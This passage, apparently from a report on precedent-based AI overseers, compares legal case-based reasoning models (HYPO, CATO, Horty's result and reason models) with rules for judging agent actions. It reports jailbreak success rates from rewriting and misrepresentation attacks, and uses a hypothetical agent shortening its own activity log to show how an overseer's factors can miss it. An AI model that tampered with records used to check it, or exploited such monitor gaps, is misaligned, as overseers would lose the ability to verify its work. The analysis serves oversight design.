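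The voting procedure could do badly on a new kind of case. If a judge decides that none of the 15 retrieved cases is a precedent, the program treats this as a tie with no votes and adopts the decision in the closest case, although passing the case to a person would be safer. In the office, a careful judge could reject every retrieved edit as irrelevant to the agent's activity log, and the program would still allow the log edit because the closest case was harmless.

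### Cases in a model's own safety reasoning

Another comparison of cases with rules concerns how a model decides which of its own users' requests to refuse, so it is only indirect evidence about overseers. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether open models do better with a detailed code of rules or with a short code and illustrative cases.

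The motivating example is an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts for practice. A model that follows a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, although the exercise harms nobody. A past case could show the model that the setting matters.

In the first experiment, Jin and colleagues gave the models the code or the cases as instructions, without further training. They then sent three kinds of harmful requests: plain ones, ones that a second model had repeatedly rewritten to get past the target's defences, and ones that used persuasion that misrepresented who was asking or why. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with, so lower is better.

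| Model | Guidance | Plain request | Repeated rewriting | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 0.6 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| | Detailed rules | 2.6 | 78.3 | 62.3 |
| | Cases and short rules | 0.3 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | None | 1.3 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| | Detailed rules | 0.6 | 58.5 | 51.1 |
| | Cases and short rules | 0.0 | 55.2 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 6.2 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
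| | Detailed rules | 1.6 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
| | Cases and short rules | 0.3 | 48.4 | 19.8 |

Cases did better than detailed rules in every comparison. For the two LLaMA models, though, attacks usually succeeded more often with either kind of guidance than with none. The smaller model complied with 19% of the misrepresented requests when it had no guidance, and with 56% when it reasoned with cases. The only exception was the larger model with cases, which complied with misrepresented requests about as often as it did without guidance. Deepthought-8B, a model built to reason in steps, improved with both cases and rules.

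On plain requests, cases cut the smaller LLaMA model's failures from 0.6% to 0.3%, so an office that tested only those would have missed the large increase in failures under attack. These models date from 2024, and a current one may make better use of cases or written rules, but a developer would still need to compare the finished overseer with the same model running without its store of cases.

Detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules draw a model's attention to alarming words. Their test included a harmless request about how to "eliminate jobs at my company", and a model checking for violence may react to "eliminate". The researchers also suggest that a long list of forbidden categories makes a model overlook dangers that are not on it.

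Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of cases from the benefit of shorter rules, because the version with cases also had much shorter rules. Jin and colleagues do not report testing the short rules alone or the long rules with cases added. The experiment also put illustrative cases in the instructions, whereas an overseer would retrieve precedents that people had decided.

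A second experiment trained LLaMA-3-8B and Deepthought-8B on reasoning of each kind, using about 500 requests, and then tested them without special instructions. This time, the cases did not make LLaMA easier to attack. When harmful requests were repeatedly rewritten, it complied with 30.5% of them after training with cases, 38.0% after training with detailed rules, and 44.4% without training. For Deepthought-8B, the two kinds of training gave similar rates, 78.6% and 79.9%. Training it to refuse without any reasoning lowered the rate to 51.4%, but models trained this way also refused many harmless requests.

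Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some of its outputs. A model lost a point for complying with a harmful request, got no points for refusing without reasons, and gained a point for refusing with reasons. LLaMA-3-8B's compliance with repeatedly rewritten harmful requests fell to 20.4%, and the share of harmless requests it answered rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1%. These are good results for the method as a whole, but they don't show that cases were responsible, because no model went through the same reinforcement learning with the detailed rules.

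### Using rules and cases together

In practice, few people use only cases or only rules. Chen and Zhang point out that online communities argue over particular cases when they draft their rules, and return to cases when a rule is ambiguous. Some overseers also combine the two, such as the Workerville judge, which has both written criteria and precedents.

Lu, Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, derive the rules from the cases. CHAIRO is a content moderation system from the team behind CARO, and its training begins similarly. A model first learns from retrieved posts to make up its own comparison cases. A second model reads the post being moderated and these comparisons, then writes a rule that connects them. In a final round of training, the first model learns to produce a rule, an analogy, its reasoning and a verdict.

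In one example, a user writes that by exam standards, discriminating against people with low scores doesn't count as discrimination. A model that checked the post step by step found no insult or attack on a specific group and labelled it safe. CHAIRO compared it with the claim that a low score means low ability, which also demeans some students, and labelled it unsafe.

CHAIRO scored an average F1 of 89.2 on a moderation dataset. The same base model scored 83.9 after training on reasoning without explicit rules, and 84.7 when another model wrote the rules from single posts. A system that retrieved 32 similar posts for each new post and had a separate model derive a rule from them scored 86.9. Rules derived from several cases were therefore more useful than rules derived from one.

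The explicit rules seem to have contributed less than good comparison cases, at least on this dataset. Lu and colleagues attribute a gain of 5.3 points to the rules, but that figure comes from a comparison that adds both analogies and rules. When they left out only the final stage of training, which adds the rules, F1 fell by 1.2 points to 88.0. It fell by 2.3 points when they kept the rules but used random posts instead of similar ones at the start.

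Three experienced moderators compared CHAIRO's rules with rules written from single posts, and preferred CHAIRO's in 85% of 100 pairs. CHAIRO's rules also raised a different model's F1 from 74.3 to 88.7. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules generalize. But the rule in the exam example only says that the post indirectly discriminates against a group, which is a verdict on that post. A second model given such a rule has practically been given the answer. An office could not add it to a policy and apply it to the next case, as it could with a rule about backups. *LiSA* more directly compares stored cases with general policies that a model induces from them.

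Like CARO, CHAIRO does not look up decided cases after training, so correcting a precedent cannot change its behaviour. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a drastic change in moderation standards might require retraining or new rules.

A system from Contextual AI also has a part that people can edit, but that part contains policy text. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system retrieves the passages of a hate speech policy that seem relevant to a post and gives them to a language model. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means having a model answer using retrieved documents. The model decides whether the post violates the policy and explains its decision by referring to the passages. The policy contains examples and borderline cases as well as definitions, so even this system does not rely on rules alone.

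On HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 test posts, the system's F1 was 98.8. OpenAI's moderation service scored 99.6 when restricted to its hate categories, so retrieving policy text gave no advantage in accuracy on this test. The benefit appeared when the policy changed. Willats and colleagues wrote 1,380 new test posts about Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). They added those groups to the policy's list of protected groups and changed nothing else, and the system scored 97.2. Two other guardrails scored 42.0 and 14.3 at their hate-only settings, but neither had instructions to protect these groups, so their low scores mostly reflect a different policy.

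A single edit to a list can thus change the outcome for a whole class of posts, while the same change in a precedent store would probably take several new precedents. But the edit can also affect posts about other groups. When Willats and colleagues took one group at a time off the list, the system correctly allowed at least 97% of the posts about that group. However, removing homeless people lowered its detection of hate against Trump voters from 94% to 85%, and removing furries lowered it to 86%. They suspect that overlapping terms in the policy caused these drops. Whoever edits a rule therefore needs to retest cases that the edit was not supposed to affect.

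These results come from the system's own vendor. HateCheck's posts also follow templates with clear right answers, so they favour a written policy more than ambiguous posts would. Willats and colleagues warn that any gap in the policy becomes an error, however capable the model is. If the office's policy didn't cover activity logs, searching it would help as little with the log edit as searching the store.

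## What makes a precedent relevant, and when can it be set aside?

The judges in Chen and Zhang's experiment had to decide for themselves which of the 15 retrieved cases counted as precedents. Courts face the same task. Lawyers agree that a precedent governs a later case if the two cases are the same, but no two cases are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a long dispute over in which respects the cases have to match.

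A precedent's relevance depends on the features that matter legally, not on everyday resemblance. In a famous line of liability cases, judges treated a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car because they all posed a danger that people could not see. Researchers in AI and law therefore built programs that compare only the legally relevant features of cases.

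### How HYPO compared cases

HYPO, the trade secrets program from the 1980s, described disputes with 13 *dimensions*, which are aspects of a dispute that can help one side more or less strongly. As Rissland and colleagues explain, one dimension was the number of times the plaintiff had disclosed its own secret. The plaintiff's claim is strongest with no disclosures and weakens with each one. Another dimension ranked security measures on an eight-point scale, from minimal measures to non-disclosure agreements with employees. HYPO had only 33 cases, far too few for a statistical method to learn which features mattered, so its developers supplied that knowledge by hand.

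To find the best precedents, HYPO compared the dimensions that each stored case shared with the new one. It ranked one case above another only if the first shared all the dimensions that the second did and at least one more. In one dispute, the precedent *Space Aero* shared three dimensions with the new case and *Automated Systems* shared two. HYPO did not rank *Space Aero* higher, because at least one of the two was not among the three.

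The same method works with the office's factors. The arguable case, in which the user asks the agent to delete a shared folder that has a backup, has B1 (irreversible), B2 (other people's data), A1 (authorised) and A2 (backup). Three cases in the office's store resemble it:

- The deletion of a shared folder without a backup, which a reviewer blocked, shares B1, B2 and A1.
- The deletion of the user's own old drafts with a backup, which a reviewer allowed, shares B1, A1 and A2.
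- The overwriting of a colleague's spreadsheet, which a reviewer blocked, shares B1 and B2, assuming that the agent could not undo it.

The first case ranks above the spreadsheet case because it shares the same two factors with the target, plus A1. Neither deletion ranks above the other, because each matches the target in a way that the other does not. AgentAuditor's formula nevertheless put them in a definite order in the earlier example, with scores of 0.89 and 0.85.

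HYPO then generated an argument in three steps. In the arguable case, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Cite.** The side that wants to block the deletion cites the shared-folder precedent.
2. **Distinguish.** The other side replies that this folder has a backup, and cites the old drafts as a counterexample.
3. **Rebut.** The first side answers that the drafts belonged to the user, while these documents belong to colleagues.

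In the second step, a difference counts as a distinction only if it makes the new case weaker for the side that cited the precedent. If the new deletion also lay outside the agent's task, that difference would not count, because it would strengthen the case for blocking.

HYPO takes its name from hypotheticals, the invented cases that judges and law professors use to test an argument. The program could take a real case and move it along a dimension, such as by making it more extreme. A reviewer in the office could do the same with the arguable case by imagining that the backup is a day old, then a month old, then on a drive that nobody has tested. If the reviewer's answer changes between a day and a month, the age of the backup matters and belongs in the record. In *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, Bench-Capon (2023) discussed how hypotheticals could fit into a recent framework of standard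 argument patterns.

### Playing a difference up or down

Kevin Ashley, one of HYPO's creators, and his student Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO replaced dimensions with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) lists 13 factors for the plaintiff and 13 for the defendant. The office's six factors are of this type. Such factors make cases easy to compare, but someone has to decide in advance how old a backup can be before A2 no longer applies.

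CATO also arranged its factors in a hierarchy, which links each factor to the broader concerns it supports or undermines. Suppose a plaintiff won an earlier case because the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, and in the new case the defendant bribed an employee instead. The defendant can point out the difference, and the plaintiff can *downplay* it by moving up the hierarchy, because deception and bribery are both questionable means of getting information. If there had been no bribe either, the defendant could *emphasise* the difference by arguing that nothing in the new case supports that concern.

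An advocate chooses whichever reading helps their side. In the office's arguable case, the side that wants to allow the deletion would say the backup addresses the concern about lasting loss, because colleagues could still recover their documents. The side that wants to block it could treat the backup as a sign that the user had acted responsibly. The first user had also shown some responsibility by giving explicit permission, and the reviewer still blocked that deletion, so the backup would add little that the reviewer had not already considered.

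Rissland and colleagues report that in a controlled experiment, CATO taught basic skills of case-based argument as well as an accomplished human instructor did. This is evidence that CATO's argument moves resemble those of competent lawyers, but it does not show which side should win a case, which an overseer has to decide.

### When does a precedent force the outcome?

A *forced outcome* is a decision that the precedents require, because any other decision would contradict them. The philosopher John Horty developed two formal models of when an outcome is forced, the *result model* and the *reason model*. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out both and gives an example. An airline refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, even though it is on a leash or in a cage. A court finds no discrimination, because the crocodile is a safety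 or hygiene risk. Later, an airline refuses to carry a dog that also presents a risk and is also restrained, but the dog is the passenger's assistance animal. The second court may rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, but not merely because it is on a leash, since the first court decided that the risk outweighed this kind of restraint.

Both models describe a case by the set X of factors present, the outcome, and the reason R, which is the set of factors the decision-maker cited in support of the outcome. For the shared-folder precedent, X = {B1, B2, A1}, the outcome is "block" and R = {B1}. X_block is the set of blocking factors in X, X_allow is the set of allowing factors in X, and Y is the set of factors in the target case. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in".

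The result model ignores the reason. A precedent that blocked an action forces a block in the target case if

X_block ⊆ Y_block and Y_allow ⊆ X_allow.

This is the *a fortiori* argument in symbols. The target has every blocking factor that the precedent had and no allowing factor that the precedent lacked.

The reason model starts from the idea that a decision ranks reasons. By blocking the shared-folder deletion because of B1, the reviewer decided that B1 outweighs A1, the only factor on the other side. B1 together with any other blocking factors must then outweigh A1 too. Later reviewers may add new rankings but may not reverse an existing one. An outcome is forced if every reason that a reviewer could give for the opposite outcome would reverse a ranking. For a precedent that blocked an action, this amounts to the following test:

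R ⊆ Y_block and Y_allow ⊆ X_allow.

The only change from the result model is that R replaces X_block. The target needs to have only the blocking factors that the reviewer cited, not all those present in the precedent. For precedents that allowed an action, "block" and "allow" are swapped in both tests.

The table applies the two models to the shared-folder precedent and three target cases.

| What the agent proposes | Factors | Result model | Reason model |
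|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a shared folder, an extra step that the user approves while the agent is renaming photos | B1, B2, B3, A1 | Block forced | Block forced |
| Permanently delete the user's own folder, as asked, without a backup | B1, A1 | Open | Block forced |
| Permanently delete a shared folder, as asked, with a backup | B1, B2, A1, A2 | Open | Open |

The first row follows from the same *a fortiori* reasoning as the easy case. The user's permission does not change the outcome, because it was not enough before.

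In the second row, the folder contains nobody else's data, so B2 is absent. Under the result model, this case is open, because B2 was present in the precedent and might have made the difference. Under the reason model, the absence of B2 is irrelevant, because the reviewer cited only B1. A second reviewer who allowed the deletion would have to cite A1, and would then be ranking A1 above B1, the reverse of the first reviewer's ranking.

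The backup in the third row favors allowing the deletion and was absent from the precedent, so a reviewer may use it to distinguish the precedent. To allow the deletion, the reviewer has to cite A2, alone or with A1, because citing only A1 would contradict the first decision. The reviewer may instead follow the precedent and block the deletion, which would extend the precedent to folders that have a backup.

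Both tests are easy to check because an overseer that blocks a case must also block any case with at least the same blocking factors and no additional allowing factors. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, prove that a store is free of contradictions exactly when some classifier could follow this rule for every combination of factors and agree with all the precedents. The office could therefore test a language model by giving it pairs of cases that differ in one factor. If the model blocks a deletion but allows the same deletion when it also lies outside the task, it has made a mistake that no precedent could justify.

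The property depends on each factor always favouring the same side, which may not happen in practice. A backup normally counts in favour of allowing a deletion, but it would count against if the agent made it by copying colleagues' confidential files to an unprotected drive. The office would need a separate factor for that situation. Both models also assume that the stored precedents don't contradict each other, but precedents in real legal systems do conflict, as Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) point out in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*.

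### How much depends on the stated reason

The second row of the table shows a risk in the reason model. The reviewer who wrote "because of B1" was looking at a folder of colleagues' documents and may not have considered people deleting their own files. Yet the decision forces the overseer to block such a deletion unless it has a backup or some other new factor in its favour. If the reviewer had cited both B1 and B2, the case would be open. As Mullins notes, a reason that contains more factors constrains later decisions less, because fewer cases contain all of them.

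Reviewers need the same care when they allow an action. Suppose a reviewer allows the shared-folder deletion with a backup and cites only A2. This ranks the backup above B1 and B2 together. Later, a user asks the agent to free disk space, and the agent proposes to permanently delete a colleague's folder that has a backup. Nobody has authorised that deletion, but under the reason model the overseer must now allow it. If the reviewer had cited both A1 and A2, permission would still have mattered, and the precedent would not have settled the second case.

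A later reviewer might try to narrow an overly broad reason by reinterpreting it. For instance, the reviewer could argue that the first deletion was blocked because it was both irreversible and affected colleagues, although the record mentions only the first point. Courts do this too, and Mullins calls it *restrictive reinterpretation*. It differs from ordinary distinguishing, which relies on something new in the target case. If later decision-makers may always add more of the precedent's facts to its reason, they can eventually add all of them. The reason model then becomes the result model, and the reason the first reviewer wrote has no force of its own. Mullins argues that reinterpretation is better understood as a limited form of overruling, and looks for further restrictions on when courts may do it.

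The stored reasons in AgentAuditor are a language model's guesses, so they should not force outcomes that the facts alone would leave open. The result model is safer for such a store because it relies only on the facts and outcome of each case, although it settles fewer cases.

Matters of degree cause a similar collapse. Suppose the office records how many of the affected files belong to colleagues, instead of just noting B2. The precedent involved 500 such files and a new deletion involves 400. The smaller number is a new point in favour of allowing the deletion, so a reviewer can always use it to distinguish the precedent, even though the first reviewer cited only irreversibility. Horty found in *Modifying the reason model* that, once cases include information of this kind, his original reason model gave the same results as the result model, and he proposed a modification to keep them apart.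 In practice, an office has to choose between simple factors, which hide differences of degree, and detailed measurements, which give every later reviewer a reason to distinguish the precedent.

### What factors miss and what embeddings miss

In the novel case, the agent would shorten its own activity log along with the user's files. The case has A1 and A2 and no blocking factors. Suppose the store also contains an ordinary case in which a user asked the agent to correct the spelling in a backed-up document, and a reviewer allowed the edit because of A1. The two cases are identical on all six factors. Under both models, the overseer must therefore allow the log edit.

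The logic is sound, but the result is wrong because the description left out the one fact that would worry a reviewer. Under the reason model, a reviewer could not express that worry, because a decision to block has to cite a blocking factor and the description contains none. The error would also look certain, because the overseer would report that precedent required it to allow the edit, which is a stronger claim than saying that the edit resembled some harmless ones.

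The remedy is to add a factor, for example B4: the action changes a record that people use to check the agent. The log edit would then have a blocking factor that the spelling correction lacked, so the case would be open and a person could decide it. Somebody would also have to go through the stored cases and record which have B4. But first, somebody has to notice that the factor is missing, because a program that compares only the factors on its list cannot detect this.

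An embedding has the opposite weakness. It takes in the whole text, including the words "activity log", but it reduces all the differences between two cases to a single number. Changing "shared folder" to "team directory" may lower the similarity score as much as adding "with a backup", although only the backup matters to the decision. The score also doesn't show which side a difference favours, since a new reason to block and a new reason to allow can lower it by the same amount.

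Cosine similarity also cannot replace the two tests, because two cases get the same score whichever came first, and any threshold on that score would treat both orders alike. Whether a precedent binds can depend on the order. A decision to block a deletion with B1, B2 and A1 forces a block in a later case that also has B3. If the case with B3 had come first and the reviewer had cited all three blocking factors, that decision would not force a block in the case without B3.

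The two methods can work together. SPIRE, a legal search program that Rissland developed with her student Jody Daniels, analysed a small set of cases as HYPO does and used the best matches to search a much larger collection of texts. An overseer could reverse the order, using embeddings to find perhaps 20 candidate cases and then using factors to test which of them force an outcome. If the text search keeps finding cases about logs but no factor mentions logs, the list of factors may be incomplete.

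### Can a precedent constrain anyone without a rule?

The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin doubt that reasoning from case to case constrains a judge. They take the objection of Sunstein's critics further and argue that a judge who calls two cases alike must already have a rule about which similarities matter. If so, the rule decides the case and the comparison adds nothing; otherwise, the judge is just weighing up the new case and mentioning an old one. They conclude that a precedent binds later judges only if it lays down a rule, which those judges must apply whenever its conditions are met unless they have the authority to overrule it.

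On this view, the power to distinguish is a problem, because a judge who may add an exception to any rule is not really bound by it. The usual answer, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed, is that judges may add exceptions only within limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later ruling must keep all the conditions of the earlier one and must still support the result that the earlier court reached.

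Suppose the office treats its first decision as the rule "Block irreversible actions." A reviewer may change this to "Block irreversible actions unless there is a backup", since this is narrower and still blocks the original deletion. The reviewer may not change it to "Block irreversible actions unless the user authorised them", because that would allow the original deletion, which the user had authorised. The reviewer also may not change it to "Block actions that affect other people's data", because that would apply to reversible actions that the first rule did not cover.

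Horty argues that these two limits bind a judge even when the judge believes a different change would improve the rule more, because the limits follow from how earlier courts ranked reasons. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he proves that a model in which courts modify rules and a model in which they rank reasons permit exactly the same decisions, and he thinks the ranking better describes what courts do. Each court adds a few comparisons between reasons, and together these form an ordering that the whole community shares. A judge who broke the limits on exceptions would reverse a comparison that an earlier court had already made.

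The Oxford legal philosopher Grant Lamond, whose work inspired Horty's model, also rejects the idea that precedents lay down rules. He treats a precedent as a judgment that certain reasons were sufficient for a result in particular circumstances. It does not decide in advance what should happen when the circumstances differ. In his view, a later court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it, so distinguishing is a normal part of the practice. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, supports both accounts. He argues that the sceptics' criticisms apply at least as well to their own rule-based theories, and that those theories ignore distinguishing.

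Other philosophers doubt that reasons add anything new. In *No Reasons*, McBride (2018) argues that the core of Lamond's account permits the same decisions as Raz's rule-based account, and needs several contestable assumptions to do so. Horty's proof of equivalence gives this complaint some support. If the two descriptions always permit the same decisions, a programmer can use either.

The sceptics are right about unaided comparison. When AgentAuditor shows a language model three similar cases, nothing in the procedure prevents the model from following any one of them. Their argument is weaker against the factor models, where a program can show that a proposed decision would contradict an earlier one. A sceptic can reply that the list of factors is really a set of rules, since "irreversibility counts in favour of blocking" is a general statement that someone adopted before looking at the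 case. That is partly true, and it explains why the log edit goes wrong. But the statement leaves open how much irreversibility counts and what it outweighs. The office's reviewers decide that case by case, and the precedents record their decisions.

### Who decides which factors are present?

Before the formal tests can be applied, someone has to work out which factors a case has, which researchers call *ascribing* factors. CATO left this entirely to human analysts. It can be the hardest part of the process, because the same fact can be described narrowly or broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, although she had no contract with the company. Later courts had to decide whether that precedent covered only drinks, anything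 people consume, or any product that could injure someone if made carelessly.

The office's factor B2 raises the same difficulty. The reviewer saw colleagues' documents and recorded "other people's data". If the factor had been "files that other people rely on", it would have covered the agent's activity log, because the staff rely on the log to check the agent's work. The log edit would then have had a blocking factor from the start, even if no one had foreseen that case. But a broad factor also applies to many harmless actions, such as correcting a typing error in a shared calendar.

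Precedents can help with ascription as well as with verdicts. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (Araszkiewicz, 2024) studies legal systems based mainly on statutes, where lawyers often cite a past case to show what a phrase means. In one Polish tax case, the authority argued that a company had "incurred a cost" only when it actually bore the cost. The court accepted the company's view that documenting the cost and entering it in the books was enough. Araszkiewicz recommends storing both the winning and the rejected interpretations, with the arguments for each. The office could keep similar records for its own terms, so that a decision about whether a file in the recycle bin has been "irreversibly" deleted would guide later decisions about the same term.

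He also lists questions that lawyers ask when someone cites a past case. Is the shared feature relevant? How do the cases differ? Does a more similar case support the opposite decision? Is the precedent too old, or too recent to be well established? An overseer's prompt could include these questions, which would at least make the model look for differences before it follows a precedent.

Attempts to automate ascription began long before current language models. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley built SMILE to find factors in written descriptions of trade secret cases, and IBP to predict who would win. IBP divided a dispute into issues, predicted the winner of each one, and tested its predictions against counterexamples. IBP performed strongly and SMILE less well, so the programs were better at reasoning about the facts than at reading them.

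Modern language models read far better, but recent evidence from coding agents suggests that some factors are still hard for them to identify. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automated check had, in the office's terms, correctly found the blocking factors but wrongly added A1, the user's permission. The sample was small, and the check applied written rules instead of precedents, but any overseer that uses A1 has to judge whether the user gave permission. The legal-hold mistake that Tian and colleagues described is related.

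AgentAuditor's high scores do not resolve the question, because its tests compared final verdicts with human labels, and a judge can reach the right verdict with the wrong factors. To measure ascription directly, the office would need people to mark the factors in a sample of cases and compare them with the model's list, one factor at a time. Even a model that was right about each of the six factors 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right in only about 74% of cases (0.95⁶).

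Only some of those errors would change the outcome. If the model overlooked the backup in the arguable case, the target would look identical to the precedent and the overseer would have to block it. If the model imagined a backup that did not exist, a deletion that the precedent should have blocked would become open to argument. The office can avoid some of these mistakes by having a program, rather than the model, check whether a backup exists and who owns a file. Deciding whether "clean up the folder" gives permission to delete a colleague's documents still takes judgment.

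## How many new cases can a store settle?

A precedent can settle cases that nobody has decided yet. For example, the shared-folder decision forced a block on later deletions. *Coverage* is the share of possible or expected cases that a store can settle. Researchers measure logical coverage as the share of all possible combinations of factors for which the precedents force an outcome. They measure empirical coverage as the share of a sample of expected cases for which the store holds a usable precedent.

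### Counting forced outcomes

Each of the office's six factors is either present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. The shared-folder precedent has B1 (irreversible), B2 (other people's data) and A1 (authorised), and the reviewer blocked the deletion because of B1.

Under the result model, this precedent forces a block in every pattern that has B1 and B2 and has no allowing factor other than A1. B3 and A1 can each be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 patterns:

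- B1, B2
- B1, B2, B3
- B1, B2, A1
- B1, B2, B3, A1

Under the reason model, a pattern needs only B1, the factor the reviewer cited. B2 can be present or absent too, so the count doubles to 8. One decision therefore settles 6% of the patterns under the result model and 12.5% under the reason model.

For any decision to block, the number of forced patterns is

2ⁿ⁻ʳ × 2ᵃ.

Here n is the number of blocking factors on the office's list, a is the number of allowing factors in the precedent, and r is the number of blocking factors that a new case must share with the precedent. The result model requires the new case to share all of the precedent's blocking factors, while the reason model requires only the cited ones.

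The formula shows that close decisions settle more patterns than obvious ones. If a reviewer blocks an action that has all three blocking factors and nothing in its favour, the decision forces only that pattern under the result model. If a reviewer blocks an action that has B1 alone, despite permission, a backup and disclosure, the decision forces 2² × 2³ = 32 patterns, half of the total.

Precedents also overlap. The decision to block overwriting a colleague's spreadsheet adds nothing under the result model, because the shared-folder precedent already forces a block in every pattern the spreadsheet decision covers. The decision to allow the deletion of the user's own backed-up drafts forces the outcome in four other patterns, which brings the store's total to eight.

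The number of precedents needed to settle all 64 patterns depends on how the reviewers decide. If irreversibility always settled the matter, two precedents would be enough under the result model. They are the block just described and a decision to allow an action that has B2 and B3 and nothing in its favour. But if reviewers blocked an action exactly when its blocking factors outnumbered its allowing ones, the office would need 35 precedents. Twenty of these are ties, and 15 are cases with one more blocking factor than allowing factors. Each would need its own decision because no other decision could force its outcome.

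The number of possible patterns doubles with each added factor. CATO's 26 factors for trade secret disputes give 2²⁶ patterns, or about 67 million. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the plaintiff won a claim over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The case had three factors for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. Under the result model, it forces the outcome in 2¹⁰ × 2² = 4,096 patterns, about one in 16,000. If judges decided cases by counting factors, a complete store would need about 20 million precedents. Real disputes fall into far fewer patterns, but a lawyer who compares whole cases can nearly always find some factor that distinguishes a precedent.

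### Splitting a case into issues

Bench-Capon argued in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* that courts avoid this problem by comparing cases one issue at a time. To win a trade secret claim, a plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Each of these issues divides into smaller ones, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the plaintiff kept it secret. Bench-Capon arranged the issues in a tree, where the answers to lower issues help settle the higher ones.

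No question in Bench-Capon's tree depends on more than five factors or lower-level answers, so 2⁵ = 32 precedents are enough to settle any one question, and many need only four. The whole tree has roughly 150 combinations. Some of these cannot occur; for example, a plaintiff cannot have restricted its disclosures to outsiders without having made any. Some precedents can also settle more than one question, so Bench-Capon concluded that fewer than 150 would settle the whole tree, even under the result model. A store of this size is realistic, since Brüninghaus and Ashley's prediction program, IBP, used more than 180 cases.

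A store can settle more new cases if it uses parts of precedents. In *Mason*, the defendant said that others could easily copy the recipe, but the court still treated it as a trade secret, partly because the plaintiff had taken security measures. Suppose that in a new case the plaintiff also took security measures, but the defendant got the secret by bribing an employee. If whole cases are compared, the defendant can distinguish *Mason* because it involved a breach of confidence and no bribe. But that difference is irrelevant to whether the information was valuable, so *Mason* still counts on that question.

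The office could divide its factors in a similar way. One question might be whether anyone could permanently lose something, which depends on B1 and A2. Under the whole-case tests, the decision about the user's backed-up drafts does not govern the shared folder with a backup, because the folder contains other people's data and the drafts did not. If the reviewer had recorded that the backup removed the risk of permanent loss, that finding could apply to the folder too. The reviewers would then only have to decide whether one user's permission is enough to delete colleagues' documents.

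Bench-Capon's figure assumes a mature field, with enough decided cases to settle every question in the tree. It also assumes that each factor is clearly present or absent, although the American legal guidance behind CATO treats some factors as matters of degree, such as the "extent" of secrecy and the "amount" of effort. The law must not change, and the store must not contain biased or mistaken decisions. Bench-Capon acknowledged that none of these conditions can be taken for granted. An office with a new agent and a few dozen decisions would meet hardly any of them.

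Splitting a case also discards information about how firmly each question was answered. A tested backup on the same network and an old one in a distant archive might both lead to "no permanent loss", but a reviewer might want more evidence of permission for the archive. Bench-Capon raised a related objection to formal models that reason through intermediate steps, arguing that different factors can establish the same intermediate conclusion with different strengths. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, defended one family of these models against his criticism, so researchers still disagree about how serious the loss is.

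### Forced outcomes in datasets

The counts so far assume that decisions are consistent. To find out how often records are, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applied the result model to nine datasets, treating every row as a precedent. Its version of the model allows features with many values. For example, if someone aged 30 with five earlier offences counts as high risk, a 24-year-old with ten must count as high risk too. The researchers used statistics to determine which outcome each feature favours.

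They measured *consistency*, the percentage of cases whose recorded outcome no other case contradicts. They also counted *landmarks*, the cases whose outcome the rest of the store does not force. The landmarks alone force every outcome that the full store forces. The table gives results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | What it records | Cases | Landmarks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
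| COMPAS | Whether people reoffended within two years of an arrest | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| CORELS | Simplified COMPAS records with outcomes assigned by a rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |
| Tort | Whether Dutch law requires someone to repair damage | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Welfare | Who qualifies for a fictional benefit for hospital visits | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |
| Churn | Which customers left a fictional phone company | 7,010 | 6,009 | 95.6% |

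Only the COMPAS data come entirely from real life. They are named after a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, but this test used people's actual behaviour, not the program's predictions. Two unusual people caused much of the inconsistency. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. By the *a fortiori* argument, 4,036 people with weaker records should not have reoffended either, but 1,765 of them did. The other was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend, and her case forced the opposite outcome for about 85% of the people in the data. Together, the two cases forced contradictory outcomes for more than half of the dataset.

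High coverage is therefore of little use when the cases in the store contradict each other. Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that reoffending is not a decision, so there is no reason to expect it to follow precedent. When they reduced the records to age and number of earlier offences and assigned the outcomes by a fixed rule, the contradictions disappeared. The rule predicted reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

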